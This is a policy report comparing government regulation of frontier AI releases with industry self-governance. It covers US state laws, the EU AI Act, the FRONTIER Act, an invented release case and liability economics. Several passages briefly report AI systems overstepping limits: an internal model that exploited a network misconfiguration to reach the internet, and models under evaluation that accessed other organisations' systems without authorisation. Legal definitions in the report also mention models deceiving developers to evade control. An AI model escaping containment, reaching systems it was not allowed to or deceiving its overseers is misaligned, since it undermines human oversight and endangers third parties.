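# Government Regulation of AI Release and Deployment Compared with Market Self-Governance

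## Release, deployment and the two ways of governing them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, mainly in the United States and China, and each company mostly decides for itself when to release a new model, who may use it and what safeguards to apply. The dispute over whether to leave these decisions to the companies began in earnest in 2023, and by late 2026 it divided Congress, the White House and the industry. One approach is government regulation, in which a government sets rules on release that it can enforce. The other is market self-governance, in which companies follow their own policies and customers, insurers and investors penalize companies that are careless.

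Much of the present argument goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which held that self-regulation was an important first step but would probably not be enough. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see inside the companies (disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection) and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to release a model and perhaps to develop one. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. Several of their proposals have since been passed into law or included in bills. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add audits, licensed assessors and a power to suspend development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what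 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Where the frontier begins

A law needs a more precise definition of frontier models than "the most capable". Anderljung and colleagues defined them as models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" rather than "do" because tests and precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

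Nobody can tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, so drafters use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The 2023 paper mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). The proxy is also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a threshold on training misses.

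### Forms of release, and what a developer can undo

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. Deployment means putting it to use in a product, a service or an organisation's own work. A company can therefore deploy a model internally for months without releasing it.

A model used only inside the company is the easiest to withdraw, because the developer can stop, retrain or delete it without customers noticing. But thieves can steal its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and a model that works as an agent can affect the outside world from inside the laboratory. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models under evaluation got into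 other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

When a developer releases a model only to selected partners, the developer's control depends on what they receive. It can immediately cut off partners who query the model on its servers, but it can only trust partners who hold the weights not to share them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

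Customers with paid access use the model through an app or through an interface that takes requests from their own software. The developer keeps the weights, so it can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. These measures don't undo harm that users have already done with the model, and users keep its outputs, which can be used to train an imitation. In March 2023 Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to build a rough copy of ChatGPT for less than $600. Withdrawal also gets harder as more customers build their operations on a model. Anderljung and colleagues advised against uses in which a quick withdrawal would itself be dangerous.

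Releasing a model's weights openly is the only form of release that nobody can reverse. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has downloaded the model can post it again. Users can remove the safeguards, and a developer that publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone adopt it. The same loss of control benefits researchers and small firms, who can study and adapt the model without asking permission and keep sensitive data on their own machines. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a developer that withholds a dangerous capability delays its spread only for a limited time.

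Whether a release can be reversed affects the choice of regime. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers come after a release, and they can lead a developer to correct it if it is reversible. If the weights are open, these penalties can punish the developer and deter others, but the model remains available.

### One release under three regimes

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model that finds flaws in software better than anything on sale. When Larkfield's own testers bypassed the model's safeguards, it also wrote working attacks on hospital networks in 3 out of 100 attempts. Larkfield wants to sell access in March, and a rival plans to launch in April.

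| Regime | Who decides on the launch | Who can object beforehand | What an objection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market self-governance | Larkfield's managers, under the company's own policy | Its staff, board, hired auditor, insurer, investors and customers | Cost the company money, people or reputation |
| State regulation by licence | A public agency | The agency's testers, and anyone whom the procedure admits | Stop the launch, unless a court overrules the agency |
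| Co-regulation | Larkfield, within a safety framework that it wrote and the law makes binding | A licensed assessor and the agency above it | Bring a fine or a suspension |

The hospitals have no say in the first row unless they are customers. They can sue after an attack under all three regimes.

A current example of self-governance is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee receive the reports. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Larkfield could comply fully and still launch in March.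 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and called voluntary commitments the operative mechanism for the most capable systems. That was one analyst's judgement, but the signing of the accord five months later is consistent with it.

Government regulation does not have to include the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, would test models before release. Testing would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. In the invented case, officials would learn of the 3 attacks in 100 and could warn the hospitals, if CAISI had enough staff to finish the test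 by March.

Co-regulation depends on who judges the company's own rules. Suppose Larkfield's framework forbids release above 5 successful attacks in 100. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework will pass a model that stays within that limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the newsletter writer amuse explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, assessors of the very largest developers would also judge whether the framework, followed as written, is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It also matters who pays the assessors. Lorica points to the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that issued them. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body with independent standards and long experience studying how products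 fail.

### Market failure and government failure

The case for regulation rests on two market failures. The first is the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Patients in an attacked hospital neither bought nor sold access to Larkfield's model, so its price will not reflect their losses unless a court holds Larkfield liable for them. Competition worsens the problem because a company that delays release to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not. The second failure is unequal information. The developer knows what went into training, what went wrong along the way and how the model did in internal tests. Customers, insurers and investors mostly lack that knowledge, so they cannot penalize the developer for problems they do not know about.

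The case against regulation starts with the fact that governments fail too. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the problem of knowledge fairly, although Amodei now wants strict rules. It cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislation takes years, and models keep improving from month to month in the meantime.

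The other worry is regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the firms they should control. An agency without enough expertise has to rely on the companies for facts, and large companies can bear fixed compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic's plans.

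Unequal information is therefore an argument both for and against government regulation. If customers cannot judge a model, the government has a reason to inspect it, but an inspector may be no better able to judge it than they are.

### What it means for a regime to work

A regime is effective if it changes what developers do and thereby lowers harm. Suppose an agency makes Larkfield repair its safeguards, which delays the launch by ten weeks and cuts the success rate of attacks from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100. Larkfield's conduct has changed, but harm has fallen only if attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model. The change also counts as an effect of the regime only if Larkfield would not have made it anyway. For example, a rule has no effect of its own if it orders companies to do what their insurers already demand.

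A regime is beneficial if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes through delay, lost products and concentrated power. Hospitals that would have used Larkfield's model to find and fix their own flaws also wait ten weeks. A smaller firm may drop its product because it cannot pay for the assessment, and that loss will go uncounted. Power can concentrate in the few companies that can afford to comply, or in the officials who approve or reject releases. So a regime can be effective and still do more harm than good. The same test applies to self-governance, with the harms it fails to prevent counted against it.

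### Who wants what at the end of 2026

Some support for binding federal rules comes from companies that would have to obey them. Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025, because its CEO, Dario Amodei, feared that rules written before the risks were clear would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Since June 2026 he has wanted rules similar to those for aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law that would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for damage it caused through carelessness, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

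On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, told an interviewer that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". In Congress, supporters of binding rules disagree about who should assess AI models. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models, while the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, prefer licensed private assessors.

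The three states have enacted light transparency duties. These no longer satisfy Anthropic, but they may be the easiest rules to get through Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that veto-proof majorities might exist for incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

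President Trump favors private governance. He called the September accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". The fullest account of why it might work comes from Amodei, who also wants legal requirements. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that leads by example also drives its rivals to build faster. Anthropic's own conduct gives a rough idea of how far leading by example goes. The company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice in a close race. But it is trying out a wait of only 14 days before a new top model may help build its successor, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to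 90.

Sacks wants to leave the matter to existing law. In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI face massive product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, that customers already punish unpredictable models, and that two companies with a duopoly at the frontier can slow down without anyone's permission. The last argument is strong if the duopoly is secure, but Amodei thinks it is not. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he told readers leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Lorica also starts from existing law, applied sector by sector, but would add security requirements and outside evaluators for the laboratories.

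Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an outright ban on superintelligence, which a summary of their bill defined as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could overpower humans. Casar dismissed Amodei's November essay by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The practical difficulty is defining what the law would prohibit. Lorica raises this problem about proposals to halt AI that improves itself, asking whether a company would break the law if a programmer used a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline.

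## What laws and bills require of developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to get permission before a release. The American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and tell officials when something goes badly wrong. Stricter measures, from suspension to prohibition, appear mainly in bills and proposals.

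Legislators began with more ambitious bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group on frontier models. The group's report led to a second bill, SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "much narrower than its predecessor". New York also scaled back its law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one.

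### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds. The *EU AI Act* sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, for models with what it calls systemic risk.

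The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but measures a developer's size over the previous three years. A developer is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill puts into legislative text one part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026.

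| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Compute threshold | Size test for the fuller duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Same |
| Illinois act | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | Same |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable for new models since August 2026 | 10²⁵ | None |
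| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; not passed | 10²⁶ | Three-year revenue and AI spending |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Not compared here | Revenue above $500 million |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

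All the American size tests miss a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing. It is not a large developer under the state laws, and the $50 million revenue test would keep it out of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. It still has some duties under the state laws, such as reporting incidents, but the state fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

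### Disclosure

In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which they treat a capability as dangerous, the safeguards they then apply, their use of outside evaluators, their protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using their models internally. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds but makes its framework binding. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

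The developer can also rewrite the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Larkfield, for example, could raise its limit on successful attacks on hospitals from 5 in 100 to 10 in 100 on a Monday, release a model that exceeds the old limit on Tuesday, and publish its reasons later in the month. Journalists and customers could object, but Larkfield would not have broken its framework.

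Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that laboratories already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

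California's requirements also cover models that only the developer can use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded control. This definition leaves out a case close to Larkfield's, in which a criminal directs the model at every step of an attack on hospitals,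 because the model has acted under human oversight and computer code is not on the list of weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list, so help with one would count if that help is not publicly available and the harm could be large enough.

Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois, a large developer must also file a statement naming its owners and contacts and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar national register with a fine of $10,000 a day.

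Supporters of these laws think disclosure suits a field where nobody knows the right technical standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. This is a good reason to start with disclosure but a weaker reason to require nothing more, since publishing a risk reduces harm only if somebody with influence over the developer acts on it.

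### Incident reports

The states differ most on how quickly a developer must report an accident. California gives it 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has happened. All three require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

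California's definition of a reportable incident excludes many events that a regulator might want to hear about. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Deception counts without an injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When an internal OpenAI model got onto the internet in September 2026, the definition would have required OpenAI to report it only if someone was hurt or the model had also deceived the company in that way.

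The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to the weights or any loss of control. This would warn officials of near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. Officials would also receive reports of trivial incidents, because the bill does not define "loss of control".

The public would see little of this directly, because the state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The laws do require annual summaries that omit company names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

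In Europe, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the damage it causes. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Whistleblower protection

Officials can check a developer's reports only against what they already know, and most of the people who know more work for the developer. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to fix the problem. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the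 reports with directors and officers every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the developer's action. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a heavy burden, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can award legal fees and order a halt to the retaliation while the case continues.

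The protection's weak point is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on Larkfield's sales team who came across the hospital results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of danger. Illinois uses the same narrow definition. New York's amended act and the FRONTIER Act have no whistleblower section. The Great American AI Act draft included protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

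### Third-party audits

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require an outside check. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether it has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The fine for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

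The FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois audit clause almost word for word and would apply it to large developers nationally. For very large developers, it adds the licensed assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations. They would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, an assessor would count a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion disaster as a $20 million cost, and would approve a model expected to bring $30 million in benefits. A more useful model could therefore be allowed to carry more risk. People who would bear the disaster without sharing in the benefits might not accept that trade-off, and the 1 in 1,000 estimate would be little better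 than a guess.

If the assessor finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must inform the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, withholding records or not replying, but it contains no fine for failing the assessment. Unless the department's own rules added one, a developer could publish a bad report and carry on, as long as the danger was not imminent.

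The rules for assessors try to avoid the problem with credit-rating agencies, which depended on the firms they graded. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose the licence if it missed inadequate safeguards in models it approved. But the developer still chooses and hires the assessor, and the bill shields assessors from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except victims' claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An assessor's main reason to be strict is therefore the risk of losing its licence, which depends on an official being willing to revoke it.

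### Testing before release

The state laws require a developer to have a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities and reviews the results when deciding on a release. They do not directly require the developer to test a model, but it must carry out the testing it has promised in the framework.

European law, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, directly requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws because it includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU, with no minimum number of deaths.

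The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the details. Experts including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its safety chapter with industry and other participants. The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still meet the duties in the act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories run a full risk assessment before they release a new model in the EU or significantly update an old one. They send the results to the AI Office in a model report before the model goes on the market.

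A signatory can file the report and launch without waiting for approval, and the AI Office can ask questions afterwards. The penalty makes this arrangement stronger than the state laws. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, and Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties* gives the alternative maximum of €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine providers for refusing information or access to a model as well as for breaking the main duties. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that the Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules against models that were already on the market in August 2025.

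In a November 2026 essay, which is not itself a bill, Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Developers would have less freedom to choose easy tests, but this system would need many more skilled testers than one in which officials read the company's own results.

### Power to suspend a model

None of the three state laws lets an official take a model off the market, but Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

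The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the US Secretary of Commerce, for cases of "imminent catastrophic risk". It works in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for 45 days at most. It can stop development, release or internal use, wholly or in part.
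3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.
5. A federal court in Washington can strike down a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

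Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. These clauses would stop a developer from relaunching the same system under a new name. They would do little about open weights, because an order binds the developer and people acting in concert with it, not strangers who have already downloaded the files.

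Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order is issued. A mistaken order could keep Larkfield's model off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, and by then its rival would have launched. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a court could order a suspension, and only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same threshold for harm, so the main disagreement is over who acts before the facts are settled. Requiring a court order first protects developers from hasty or political orders, but it also leaves the model running during the court case, which is worst when a danger can spread within hours.

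The FRONTIER Act would guard against political use by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a power limited to imminent danger suits sudden emergencies better than slow ones, because a model that steadily makes attacks easier might never meet the test.

### Licensing and prohibition

Under a licensing system, a developer has to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, and if the authority does nothing, the model stays unreleased. Anderljung and colleagues discussed this for frontier models in 2023, but no American state has adopted it. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating without a filing, but officials there have no safety test by which to refuse a complete one. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors rather than models. China comes closer to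 licensing by requiring providers of certain public AI services to file with the authorities before launch.

Amodei's proposals are also close to licensing. The government could block risky training runs as well as releases, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Unlike the other instruments, the wait restricts what a company does with its own model. Disclosure would not get companies to wait, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals a lead even if everyone can see what it is doing.

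The strictest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which is its main advantage if nobody knows how to make adequate ones. But they would still have to decide which models the ban covers, and a company whose model was wrongly included would lose its whole product.

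### What Larkfield would have to do

Suppose Larkfield had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. Its new model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Larkfield plans to launch the model in California and the EU in March 2027, and it has signed the EU's Code. The last column assumes that the FRONTIER Act has passed and is fully in effect. Under the Act, Larkfield would be a large developer but not a very large one.

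| Stage | California | European Union | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Publish and follow a framework; send summaries of internal-use risks; run an anonymous reporting channel | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; test the model; reduce systemic risks; secure the weights | Register; publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums; send summaries of internal-use risks |
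| By launch day | Publish a transparency report with risk results | Send a model report to the AI Office | Publish a transparency report with risk results |
| After launch | Review the framework yearly; explain material changes within 30 days | Keep managing risks; reassess before a significant update | Same framework duties as California; yearly compliance audit |
| After an incident | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
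| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension |

Larkfield could launch in March under all three. They differ mainly in who would learn about the 3 attacks in 100. The EU defines systemic risk broadly enough that Larkfield would probably have to include the result in its report to the AI Office. In California, it could argue that an attack directed by a human is not a catastrophic risk and leave the result out. The FRONTIER Act would make that argument harder and increase the penalty for not publishing on time. A required report published 60 days late could cost Larkfield $60 million, compared with $1 million in California if the court counted one violation.

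### One national rule or fifty

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and pass general laws that do not single out AI developers. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date. Axios reported that the Great American AI Act draft had a broader ban on state laws about developing models, but limited it to three years.

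The best argument for a national rule is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If state laws differ, the developer must either follow the strictest or withhold the model from some states, so legislators in California or New York in effect decide for people who cannot vote them out. Even if the laws are similar, the developer must deal with several registrations, fees and agencies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists avoiding such a patchwork among the sponsors' aims. In return for preemption, the FRONTIER Act offers larger fines than the state laws, a broader definition of incidents and a power of suspension that no state has.

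So far, though, the state laws are fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard. A developer can use nearly the same framework and transparency report in all three states, and if it reports incidents within the 72 hours that the other two states allow, it also meets California's deadline.

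Congress has also taken up ideas from the states. New York shortened California's 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours and added a register of developers, Illinois added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act includes all three features. A permanent ban on state laws would end this experimentation and leave Congress to correct any mistakes. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, neither the department nor the states could extend these duties to them.

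The federal act also risks leaving a gap between state and federal rules, because its ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, while developers would get up to a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits. Very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the department had licensed the first one able to take the work, and the department would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Enforcement would rest largely with an administration whose president opposes binding rules, although state attorneys general who opted in could also sue under the act.

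Some on the right also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Amodei proposes a federal minimum that states may exceed, which would close the gaps but give up the single rule that companies want. Illinois has already enacted a narrower compromise. A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal standard that the state has approved, if that standard is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and audits. This spares the developer duplicate work, and the state can withdraw its approval if the federal rule becomes weaker.

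## Economic theory on liability, insurance and safety rules

Without these laws, the victims of an AI system could still sue the company that built it. David Sacks argues that this threat already gives Anthropic and OpenAI strong reason to be careful. Economists' standard test of such a claim comes from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which compares making an injurer pay after the harm (liability) with requiring precautions before it (regulation). The choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

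Shavell (1984) thought that society had mostly chosen sensibly in leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. A frontier model can cause both kinds of harm, so the four determinants do not all favor the same approach.

### The four determinants applied to a frontier developer

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that potential harm is distributed across all firms. The regulator has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, each firm can fit its precautions to its own risk. Larkfield's engineers know their model far better than any official does, which favours liability.

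The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. A uniform standard does little damage if firms pose similar risks, and an agency supervising only a handful of developers could study each one separately. Shavell also considered a case where the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. For instance, an intelligence service might know that a terrorist group wants help with a pathogen. A developer that underestimates such a threat will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

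**Ability to pay.** Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could survive a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout was less confident about the start-ups, among which he counted Anthropic, then earning about $2 billion a year. Anthropic has since grown much larger, reporting revenue of $17 billion for a single quarter in its securities filing of November 2026. The largest developers could therefore pay for a $1 billion disaster, the threshold for a catastrophe under the state laws, but none could pay for one that cost trillions. Ability to pay thus favours liability for harms up to the tens of billions and regulation beyond that.

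Victims often do not sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the code, and the attacker may have used open weights that someone else had altered. The victim and the developer may also be in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that scholars have barely worked out who should be held responsible for AI harms that cross borders and who should pay for them. Because lawsuits are less likely, the case for regulation is stronger for criminal misuse than for, say, an accident in which a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files and leaves a log.

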